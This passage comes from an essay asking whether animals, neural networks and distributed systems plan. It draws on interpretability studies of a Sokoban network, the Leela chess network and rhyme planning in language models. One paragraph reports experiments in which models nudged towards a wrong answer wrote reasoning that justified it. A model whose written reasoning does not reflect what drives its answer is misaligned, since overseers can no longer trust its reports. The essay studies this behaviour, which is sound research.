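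where *u* is the inborn value of what comes next, *w* is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning. The second memory changes by the same rule. Something that regularly precedes food therefore becomes rewarding itself, as a click does for a rabbit that has often heard it before a meal.

Suppose food is worth 10 and α is one half. If a raven takes the stone to the apparatus and gets food three times, the value it assigns to the apparatus rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The value it assigns to taking the stone lags behind, at 0, then 2.5, then 5. Lind's model turns values into probabilities by giving each option a weight that rises exponentially with its value. In the simplest version, a raven choosing between a stone worth 5 and three useless objects worth 0 takes the stone 98% of the time. If the tray also holds a snack worth 4, it still takes the stone 72% of the time. The numbers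 are invented, so the resemblance to the ravens' 74% means nothing, but the example shows how apparent self-control can arise without any thought of the future.

Lind simulated the raven experiments, and an earlier one in which orangutans and bonobos chose a tool and waited up to 14 hours to use it. The simulated animals reproduced the main patterns. He also points out that the experiment with the immediate reward was the ravens' last. By then they had more rewarded practice with the stone and the token, which may also explain why their choices became perfect.

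Lind's paper concludes that associative learning could account for these results. Stockholm University's *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking* goes further and presents the study as rejecting human-like planning in these animals. A simulation cannot rule out such planning, because it shows only that the choices don't require foresight, and a raven with foresight would make them too. Lind agrees with Kabadayi and Osvath that the birds had aims and options, rated the options and acted on the ratings, but they disagree about whether the ratings came from a prediction.

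Lind and a colleague, Jon-And, later widened the argument, claiming that animals remember sequences too poorly to simulate events at all. *Short letter with evidences of the use of models* quotes a reply that cites "overwhelming evidence" to the contrary from predictive maps, cognitive control and active sleep. Evidence from sleep is not about an animal's choices, so the reply doesn't rest on behaviour of the kind the ravens showed.

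A better behavioural test would use tools that had been rewarded equally. Ravens could learn to use a stone in one apparatus and a stick in another, earning the same food equally often with each. The experimenter would then show them which apparatus was coming and offer both tools an hour later. Both tools would have the same learned value, so that value couldn't explain a preference for the right one on the first trial.

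### Sokoban without a planning module

Researchers can run thousands of such tests on a computer program. *An investigation of model-free planning* defines planning by behaviour and lists three signs of it: coping with a huge variety of new situations, learning from relatively little data, and making good use of extra time to think.

Its main test is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle becomes unsolvable. Each level had four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. The researchers trained their network by trial and error on 900,000 levels and held back others for testing.

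The network is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a standard component that keeps a memory for each region of an image and updates it from the memories nearby. The main version of DRC stacks three of these and runs the stack three times before every move, using the same connections each time. Its memory carries over to the next move, so it can continue earlier work. Nothing in the design represents a search tree or predicts the next position.

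| Network | Planning procedure in its design | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future steps | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Builds a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeatedly updates the values of places | 12% | 56% |

DRC beat every network that had a built-in planning procedure. It also beat the ResNet, a deep network that processes each image in a single pass and had about 25 times as many adjustable numbers as DRC. When the researchers added boxes, up to seven, DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points, while I2A's reported drop was 34 points.

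To test learning from little data, the researchers trained DRC on only 10,000 levels. It did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. A smaller version, with one component and one run per move, did 33.5 points worse. To test the effect of thinking time, they made the trained network do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised its success rate by about 5% on levels that a weaker network had failed ten times, but did not help a network with simpler memory.

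These results are strong evidence against memorisation. A single maze with 40 open squares allows 3.3 million arrangements of four boxes and a player, and DRC has only about two million adjustable numbers in total to handle all mazes. But the first two marks of planning come in degrees, and the paper gives no cut-off. If solving 99% of new levels shows that DRC plans, then solving 92% seems to show that the plain convolutional network plans too.

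The gain from waiting looks like more specific evidence of planning, since it shows that the network keeps working on a puzzle before it moves. Most of the network's updates combine information from neighbouring squares, so the extra steps may help it take in the whole board. They may also let it revise a plan. Both would raise its score, so researchers could tell which was happening only by examining the network's internal activity, as some have since done.

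### A table with an answer for everything

*An investigation of model-free planning* defends its behavioural definition of planning with the hypothetical case of a deep network that has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. The paper questions whether a definition should exclude this network because of how it works inside.

In 1981, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described an extreme case, a machine that holds a typed conversation of up to an hour by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When the human types a first remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the human's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person, though it only looks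 things up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processes that produce it. Likewise, a system could act as a planner would by looking up its actions in a table that covers every situation, so whether it plans also depends on how its behaviour is produced.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. To predict a chess program, for example, it is usually better to look for the best move than to study the code. Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. He excluded a lectern, because assuming that it wants to stay where it is tells us nothing we didn't already expect. By this standard, a lookup table is a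 planner if it always acts as a planner would.

Two readers had a similar disagreement in a discussion of Kumar and Kokotajlo's broad definition, which counts procedures "relevantly similar" to planning. One objected that a table could contain the best possible policy but never improve its planning, because its entries are fixed. The other replied that under such a broad definition, anything that acts like a planner is one. A table can even improve its planning in a sense, if its entries produce actions that help achieve the goal an observer would ascribe to it. For example, one entry might make a robot look up to find the door, and a later entry might direct it through.

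Both readers were partly right. The robot is better placed after looking up, but nothing in the table represents where the door might be or why looking helps, so the prediction role is still unfilled. Someone playing against the table will still do best to follow Dennett's strategy and expect a planner's moves, but predicting a system this way leaves open how it works.

Defenders of behavioural tests often reply that such tables could never be built. If a person could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would have to cover 10⁹⁰ sequences, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block needed only a logically possible case, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But the table's size matters a great deal when testing a real animal or program, because a system that handles far more situations than it could store must work out some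 of its responses.

A system can choose the same moves as a planner without working out their consequences. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program can play perfectly by dividing the number of matches by four and removing the remainder. From 19 matches it takes three, leaving 16. This one-line rule works for piles of any size and plays as well as a program that searches the entire game, but it doesn't predict what either player will do.

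Another reply appeals to the table's origin, since the obvious way to fill in the entries is to plan. But planning done in advance, whether by the programmers in Block's example or by Stockfish for the searchless chess network, doesn't make the table a planner. The entries might not come from planning at all, since an animal could learn the four rules of the two-step task by trial and error.

Imitations of planning break down when conditions change. If the rules of the match game allow players to take up to four matches, the right move from 19 is to take four and leave 15. A planner given the new rule can work this out, but a system using the old shortcut still takes three. Kumar and Kokotajlo expect systems to work in a narrower range of conditions when heuristics replace calculation.

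That suggests how to test a suspected planner, but the test is not conclusive. The designer of an imitation can add a shortcut for each change the tester thinks of, as the route reversals in the two-step task showed. A real planner may also fail if it has no information about the change. The rats that had not tasted the sugar again, for example, kept performing the first action.

### What behaviour can rule out

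Behavioural tests are at their best when they have a definite rival to exclude:

| Result | Explanation it excludes | Explanation still available |
|---|---|---|
| Rats press less for spoiled food | A stored value for pressing alone | Stored forecasts of where actions lead |
| People switch after a win by a rare route | Repeating whatever won | Fixed responses to the last result or to the lucky screen |
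| Ravens take the useful object on the first trial | Guessing, or a habit formed during the tests | Value that the object gained in training |
| DRC solves new Sokoban levels | Memorised solutions | General rules that involve no forecasts |

Testing a system with several different surprises rules out more alternative explanations than repeating one surprise many times. If a system adjusts at once, without practice, to new rewards, routes, tools and rules, explanations that rely on shortcuts become long and contrived, and it is reasonable to believe that the system predicts. People judge one another this way, usually correctly. The judgement depends partly on what else is known about the system, such as its training and how much it can store. Richens and colleagues' theorem strengthens the case a little, but it does not show whether an agent plans with the model it contains.

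Behaviour also can't show when the planning took place, because a planner and a lookup table that another planner filled in in advance can make exactly the same moves. To tell them apart, a researcher has to alter the supposed forecast inside the system and see whether the choice changes.

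## What has been found inside neural networks that were never built to plan?

DRC, the network that plays Sokoban, has no planning procedure in its design, and its play alone can't show whether it forecasts anything. Researchers have therefore looked inside DRC and several other networks, mainly using probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as which way a box will move, from a network's internal activity. An intervention changes that activity to test whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

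A probe alone is weak evidence that a network plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict the later outputs of a model that only counts in twos (0, 2, 4, 6), which takes no planning. Only an intervention can show that the network's outputs depend on the information the probe detects.

### Arrows on a Sokoban board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gave the first internal evidence of planning in a network trained without a world model. The researchers trained a DRC network on eight-by-eight Sokoban boards with four boxes, and it solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it would store any plan square by square, because what happens at a square depends on its neighbours. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a given square, and another predicted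 the direction in which a box would next leave it. The possible outputs of each probe were up, down, left, right and never.

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square. It had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on what the board shows at that square. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give the five answers equal weight, because otherwise a probe could score well by always answering "never", which is right for most squares.

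| What the probe predicts | Score from the network's activity | Score from the board |
|---|---|---|
| The player's steps | 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the layer | 0.23 |
| Pushes of boxes | 0.87 to 0.93, depending on the layer | 0.25 |

Other probes tried to predict the player's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten. Even when given a whole layer of the network, they did only slightly better than probes that used the board. The network's plan therefore resembles a map of directions more than a schedule of moves. Where the plan includes several routes, it doesn't indicate which one the player will follow first.

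When the researchers drew the probes' answers on the board, they saw routes grow as lines of arrows, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends until the two searches meet. This method can greatly reduce the work. With three choices at each of ten steps, two searches that meet halfway cover 243 sequences each, while a single search from one end covers 59,049.

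The routes also changed. In one level, the shortest way to a target took a box down into a corridor. Pushing it in would have blocked the corridor and kept the player from reaching the other side of the box or another box. The arrows at first led through the corridor, but a longer route replaced them over the next few updates. In other levels, the network switched boxes between targets or changed a route after a wall appeared or disappeared. These cases are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the probe scores because they are individual examples from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see.

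To find out why waiting helps DRC, the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, and applied the probes after each one. Averaged over 1,000 games, the probes' arrows increasingly matched the network's later behaviour, so it was improving its plan while it waited. Early in training, the network began to solve more levels with extra time only once the probes could read its routes well.

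For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For routes the player walked, the success rate was 90% to 99%, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar strength. For routes along which a box was pushed, it was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%. In the drawn examples, the other arrows also changed, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan around the altered squares.

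### How routes grow, fail and compete

The probes don't show how the network produces its arrows. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of this question for another DRC network. That network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They found that 59 of these record routes directly. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. When they erased what these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

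The network extends its routes using what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. A kernel is a small set of connections that the network applies in the same way at every square. One kernel passes activity in the "box right" channel to the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. The connections therefore contain part of a world model that nobody built into the network. Other kernels run the same step backward from a target, and weaker ones allow a route to turn a corner.

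Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers to the channels. When a forward route runs into a wall, it picks up a negative value at its end. The backward kernels carry this value back along the route, erasing the route so that another can take over. When two routes leave a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. To test this, the researchers removed the connections between the two directions on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

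The network also tends to choose short routes, but it doesn't seem to store their lengths. Suppose one route from a box to a target is six squares long and another is ten, and each update adds one square at both ends. The short route is complete after three updates and the long one after five, so the short route may suppress the long one before it is complete. Taufeeque and colleagues used this insight to make the network take the longer of two routes. They compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, though unlike in an ordinary value function, longer routes don't have lower values.

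A race between routes can serve as evaluation. Which route wins depends on whether it would bring a box to a target and how soon, and the result determines what the player does. The comparison is biased, because the connections favour some directions over others when routes are otherwise equal, but a process can judge its options imperfectly and still be planning.

Knowing how routes grow also helped the researchers get the network to solve a larger board. It had trained on boards of ten squares by ten, and long routes tended to fade. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a level of forty by forty. That would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised patterns from its training levels.

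The account is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They studied one network in detail and found the main mechanisms in four others, but networks beyond these may work differently. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* reports signs of planning in a ResNet, but its evidence from a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, is preliminary.

### Three moves deep in a chess network

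*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero in a single forward pass, without its tree search. Garfinkel doubted that this kind of processing could contain planning. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though that move doesn't involve h4. To test this, the researchers made a second version of each position with a small change that affected which move was best. They ran the network on both versions and copied the numbers for a single square from the second run into the first.

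Across 22,500 puzzles, copying the numbers for the square the player's second move goes to, such as h4, had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it was enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Copying the numbers for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one the first move goes to, would on average have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

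Jenner and colleagues then traced how the information travels through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions. One head often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single link lowered the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. When they stopped these heads from computing what the rook could do from h4, or the equivalent in other puzzles, the effect was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe also predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

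These results show that Leela predicts and that its predictions affect its choice, at least in difficult positions. The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that a network compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, as we would expect if it had both available. Cruz also found traces of later moves, up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. A probe could read the seventh move only poorly, though better than chance, so the network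 seems to look little further ahead than that.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that correct look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They applied the network's final step to the activity in earlier layers to see which move the network would make if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move, but the last layers replaced it with a worse one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

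In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Look-ahead was still working in these positions, since information about later moves was present and disturbing it lowered the probability of the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was outweighing look-ahead. When they weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

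Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move Leela played. A program that compared the two estimates would therefore nearly always have chosen correctly between those moves. Unlike the calculation in the robot, which has no connection to the wheels, Leela's forecast in a forgotten puzzle does affect its choice, but something else affects it more. Similarly, a person who sees that a sacrifice wins but loses their nerve has still planned.

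### Writing towards a rhyme

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such a model can choose a word ahead of time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

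The Anthropic researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each stand for roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the line to suit a new ending and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end with an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting a feature for it.

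Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test for planning. A feature that is active early must point to a word that comes later. Suppressing that feature must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. If the feature matters only just before the later word appears, they call it improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later word is already in the prompt or if the intervention produces nonsense.

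They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so it had improvised the word. In programming tasks it sometimes planned. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which the program has to call item 1 because it counts from 0. When the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, features for the coming "1" were already active. When those features were suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Even within one task, the model planned only some of its words and improvised the rest.

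### Which models choose the word early?

Three papers from 2026 looked for the same thing in many more models:

| Work | Models | Main result for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion adjustable numbers | All of them plan, the small ones less |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, up to 14 billion | The rhyme is often settled early, but earlier words seldom prepare for it |
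| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, up to 70 billion | Only the largest Gemma-3 model uses rhyme information stored at the line break |

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. They added that difference at a single position, at the end of a couplet's first line. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended with the original one. They concluded that planning is universal among these models, even those with only a billion adjustable numbers.

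Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, caution that a successful change at the last word of the first line, where it worked in all 23 models, doesn't show when a model chooses its rhyme. The activity there represents the word itself, so replacing "fright" with "fear" inside the model will produce a rhyme for "fear" whether the model chooses that rhyme early or only at the end of the second line.

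The line break after that word is a better place to look. Ma and Rui used probes to read the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each family. They then replaced the activity at the line break, in every layer, with activity from a line that had a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in 67% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B but in at most 7% in the 13 other models, though replacing the activity at the line's last word worked well in most of them. Gemma-3-27B copies the rhyme information to the line break about halfway through its layers, mostly through five attention heads. The other models also have it at the line break but apparently retrieve it from the line's last word when they produce the rhyme.

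Maar and colleagues' results agree with this more than their conclusion suggests, because changes at the line break had a strong effect in only two model sizes, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The papers differ mainly over what counts as evidence of planning.

A further test by Maar and colleagues avoids the problem with the rhyme word. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. This is good evidence that the ending and the words before it are connected, but a shared topic might explain some of the connection. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may end in "night" even if the model had not selected that word in advance.

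A similar test by Hanna and Ameisen gave less support for planning. They steered the model towards a new rhyme and let it write a second line. They then removed the last word and had the model complete both this line and the original under the same steering. It produced the new rhyme equally often after either line, so the new wording had not made that rhyme more likely. However, the first line stayed in the prompt and the steering could supply the rhyme directly, which may have hidden a small effect of the wording.

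The two papers' findings are more alike on a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it should, while the two smallest always chose "a". Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a different noun shifted the choice of article in all 23 of their models. A coming word can therefore influence a small model's choice of article, and the model may still choose the wrong one.

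### Is choosing a word in advance planning?

Researchers have a reasonable case for saying that these models plan. Maar and colleagues compare the models with people, who plan parts of a sentence before they say it even though their general planning abilities are limited. Hanna and Ameisen count it as planning only if the model works back from its goal, so that the chosen word affects the words leading up to it. Writing "an" because "accountant" will come next is a very short plan of this kind. The General Problem Solver also worked back from its goal.

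Kambhampati's group has argued that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that models may still use simpler, heuristic planning, and that finding a rhyme doesn't require more. They are right, but that makes it more important to say which roles the model fills.

A word chosen in advance is a plan if it guides the words before it. It resembles one of Bratman's plans, because it settles an end and leaves the means to be filled in. It is harder to tell whether planning produced it. In the question about financial records, the model may simply associate "accountant" with the description, without evaluating any alternative. The carrot couplet provides more evidence, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active and the model used "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed. But the experiment doesn't show why the model originally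 chose "rabbit". It might have represented the line that each word would lead to and selected between them on that basis, or "rabbit" might just have had the stronger association with carrots.

Barack and Burnston would not call this planning until someone found a simulated outcome. On Bratman's account, the effect of the chosen word on the rest of the line would matter more. The disagreement is about prediction and evaluation, and an experiment could test for both. Researchers could write first lines whose most obvious rhyme leads to an absurd second line, and check whether the model activates that rhyme and then drops it before it starts to write. A rhyme dropped in this way would correspond to the Sokoban route that disappeared from the blocked corridor.

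### Plans that a model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it appears in the output and implicit if it exists only in the internal activity. An explicit plan is easier to study because anyone can read the options it lists and the predicted outcome of each, but it is hard to find out whether the answer depends on the plan.

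Maar and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues infer that the model had settled on the answer before it began to reason, so that the visible reasoning followed a hidden plan. The rhyming experiments suggest that the model could instead have drifted towards the answer without settling on it at the start. The nudge remains in the prompt, and the model can return to it at every step, just as most models return to the rhyme word.

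Written reasoning can still help a model, since one of Deng and colleagues' models did much worse without it. A researcher could test a particular forecast by editing it partway through the reasoning, for example by changing a predicted payoff from 8 to 1, and letting the model continue. If the model then switches to another option, the forecast was guiding its choice.

The final table compares these findings with the five roles. "Not shown" means that no experiment described here has established that the network fills the role, though it may still do so.

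| Finding | Aim | Options | Prediction | Evaluation | Guidance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Boxes on targets | Competing routes | Where pushes take the boxes | Obstacles erase routes, and the rest compete | Strong: altered routes redirect the player |
| Chess network | Winning, implied by its training | Some evidence of two lines | Later moves and their effects | Not shown separately | Real, but safe play can outweigh it |
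| Couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rhyme | Two candidate words | Not shown | Not shown | Strong: a new word changes the line |
| "An" before "accountant" | The coming noun | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Clear in the larger models |
| Written reasoning | Often stated | Often stated | Often stated | Often stated | Varies, and needs testing by editing the text |

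## Can planning be spread over many parts, or over generations?

No single connection in the Sokoban network plans, but together the connections form routes, compare them and steer the player. On Carlsmith's account, an agentic planner can consist of many interacting systems that do not themselves plan. If only the roles matter, those systems need not be in one head or one computer, or finish their work quickly. They might be the offices of a company or successive generations of animals.

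### Natural selection

The Propose, Promote, Act analysis counts natural selection as deliberation. Mutations supply the proposals, and differences in survival and reproduction promote some over others. Promotion and action happen together, because a variant that leaves more offspring thereby becomes more common.

Imagine a population of robots in the two rooms, where half inherit the instruction "left" and half inherit "right". Each takes the better exit in its room and leaves copies of itself in proportion to its points. After one generation, 62% of the robots turn left (8 out of every 13), and after two, 72% do. The good exit in room A then drops to 1 point. Announcing this has no effect, so 72% still turn left. Their low scores cut the share turning left to 34% in the next generation. Much like the learner, the population stores the results of past turns, but it stores them in the numbers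 of each type of robot.

Natural selection has something like an aim, because reproductive success sorts the variants, although nothing in the process represents that standard. Its options are living variants, and what actually happens to them serves as their evaluation. It involves no prediction, because being useful later does not make a mutation more likely to occur. A hare that grows a white coat in autumn is preparing for snow, but hares do this because earlier hares that did it survived and bred. No forecast of snow affected which of them bred.

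A process can take generations and still be planning, so the long timescale is not what disqualifies natural selection. Suppose a dairy farmer uses her records to predict which pairings will produce the most milk, breeds her cattle accordingly, and leaves the records to her daughter, who continues the breeding. Mutation and inheritance work as they do in wild cattle, but the farmers choose which animals mate using a forecast made before any calf exists. This is planning, even though it spans generations of both cattle and farmers.

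An ant colony looking for food is closer to planning in one respect, because it compares paths within hours. Workers try different paths, and those that find good food leave chemical signals that attract others, so no individual ant has to compare the paths. But the colony also chooses by results, since a worker has to walk each path before the colony can favour it.

### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell that contains a network of tubes and can grow large enough to see. *Intelligence* (2000), a short paper in *Nature*, reported that it can find the shortest path between two points in a labyrinth. The mould first filled the whole maze. *Acting without Central Agent* describes how the experimenters then placed oat flakes at the entry and exit, and within a few hours only the shortest connection between them remained. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis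 in an amoeboid organism* (2001) adds that the parts in dead ends shrank and that the shortest tube emerged from those already there. Because the mould already occupied every route, it only had to withdraw from all but the shortest.

Rhythmic contractions push fluid back and forth through the tubes. A tube that carries more fluid widens, which lowers its resistance and lets it carry still more. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, expressed this in two equations, which in their simpler version are roughly:

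flow = conductivity × pressure difference / length

rate of change of conductivity = flow^μ − conductivity

Conductivity is how easily fluid passes through a tube, and μ sets how strongly the flow affects it. Suppose two tubes, 10 and 12 units long, connect the same two food sources. Both start with a conductivity of 0.5, the total flow is 1, and μ is 1. The shorter tube carries 0.545 of the flow and the longer one 0.455. The shorter tube's conductivity therefore rises at first at a rate of 0.045, while the longer tube's falls at the same rate. This makes the flow more uneven, and the longer tube eventually disappears.

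Tero and colleagues simulated a maze with two places where the mould could keep either of two tubes, which gave four possible routes. Dead ends always vanished first. When μ was 1, the shortest route always survived. When μ was below 1, all four routes remained, with the shorter tubes thicker. When μ was above 1, a longer tube could survive instead of the shorter one if it started out thick enough. Experiments had shown only qualitatively how the tubes thicken, so they did not determine the exact equations for the real organism.

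Nothing in this process represents an outcome before it happens. The thickness of a tube reflects how much fluid has been flowing along a route the body already occupies. The competition resembles the one between routes in the Sokoban network, except that those routes represent pushes the player has not yet made, while the mould's tubes are the connections themselves.

The same tubes could fill the prediction role in a larger system. An engineer could let the mould solve a small copy of a maze and program a robot to follow the surviving tube's route through the full-size maze. The mould would behave as before, but its tubes would represent routes that the robot had not yet taken.

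Better evidence that *Physarum* anticipates events comes from outside the maze. It slows down in dry air, and *Acting without Central Agent* reports that after three exposures it slowed down again without any dry air. Something in the cell may therefore stand for a future event. But the mould has no effect on whether dry air comes, so it would be predicting a change in its surroundings rather than the consequences of an action. It would be planning only if it used such a prediction to choose between slowing down and carrying on.

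A system that cannot plan can still have some agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) accept a sponge larva as a modest kind of agent. The larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle.

### Aims, plans and action from different sources

In the engineer's maze, one part supplies the route and another does the moving. More generally, an argument from AI safety research divides agency into goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to carry out plans. These may be hard to separate in one person, but different systems can also supply them. A driver using a route-finding app chooses the destination and drives, while the app works out the route. A doctor treating a patient in a coma provides everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes.

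On its own, the app plans by Sutton and Barto's account, because it compares routes by their predicted times, but not by Carlsmith's, because it does not act on its plans. The driver and the app together satisfy both accounts, provided that the driver tends to follow the route.

Companies divide the work further. Suppose a bakery chain has to choose between two sites for a new shop. Its property office knows that the rent is £120,000 a year at the first site and £60,000 at the second. An analyst who has not seen the rents forecasts that the shop would earn £300,000 a year before rent at the first site and £260,000 at the second. An accountant subtracts the rents, gets £180,000 and £200,000, and recommends the second site. A manager who has seen neither the rents nor the forecasts signs the lease, and a builder schedules the work of fitting out the shop. Nobody holds the whole plan, but all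 five roles are filled. If the analyst had forecast £330,000 for the first site, the accountant would have got £210,000 and recommended that site, and the manager would have signed its lease instead.

Carlsmith gives a similar example of several programs taking over a chief executive's long-term planning. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The combination pursues high earnings by acceptable means, even though none of the programs has to pursue that goal itself.

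Chai and Railton also accept that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. The organisation matters because a collection of planners need not be a planner. For example, when traders buy goods where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive, prices in the two places move closer together. Each trader may have planned carefully, but nothing in the market compares possible prices and chooses among them.

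### A language model with notes and tools

Many recent AI agents also have several components. Chai and Railton describe an agent that buys a cinema ticket after checking the schedules, the reviews and the user's preferences. Suppose the user also wants to catch the last bus home, at 11.30. A language model lists two films, one with excellent reviews that ends at 11.15 and a weaker one that ends at 10.15. The surrounding program saves the list in a file and looks up the bus timetable. A separate checker rejects any film that would make the user miss the bus, and a purchasing tool buys a ticket for the best film left, which is the one that ends at 11.15.

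Each forward pass of the language model contributes only one token. A pass might produce part of a film title without representing anything about the journey home. The system as a whole still predicts whether the user will catch the bus, because the file and the program carry the result of each step to the next. If someone changes the time of the last bus in the timetable to 11.00, the system should buy a ticket for the second film.

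Kambhampati proposes pairing a language model with a verifier, which divides the roles in a similar way. Chai and Railton leave open whether cooperating AI agents can gain abilities that none of them has alone. Planning could be one of these abilities if it consists of the five roles.

| Case | Aim | Options | Prediction | Evaluation | Guidance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Reproductive success, not represented | Living variants | None | Actual survival and reproduction | Successful variants become more common |
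| Slime mould in the maze | Connecting the food, implied | Existing tubes | None found | Competition for flow | The body keeps the tubes that win |
| Bakery chain | Profit | Two sites | The analyst's forecasts | The accountant's subtraction | The manager signs the lease |
| Language model with tools | The user's request | Films on the list | End times compared with the bus timetable | The checker and the reviews | The purchasing tool |

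### When any object can be given the roles

If an observer may assign roles such as predicting and evaluating to any parts at all, and not just to obvious candidates like the analyst and the accountant, almost anything can be made to look like a planner. According to the philosopher Shagrir, Ian Hinckfuss pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun could count as having the functional organisation of a human being if its states were sorted in a suitable way.

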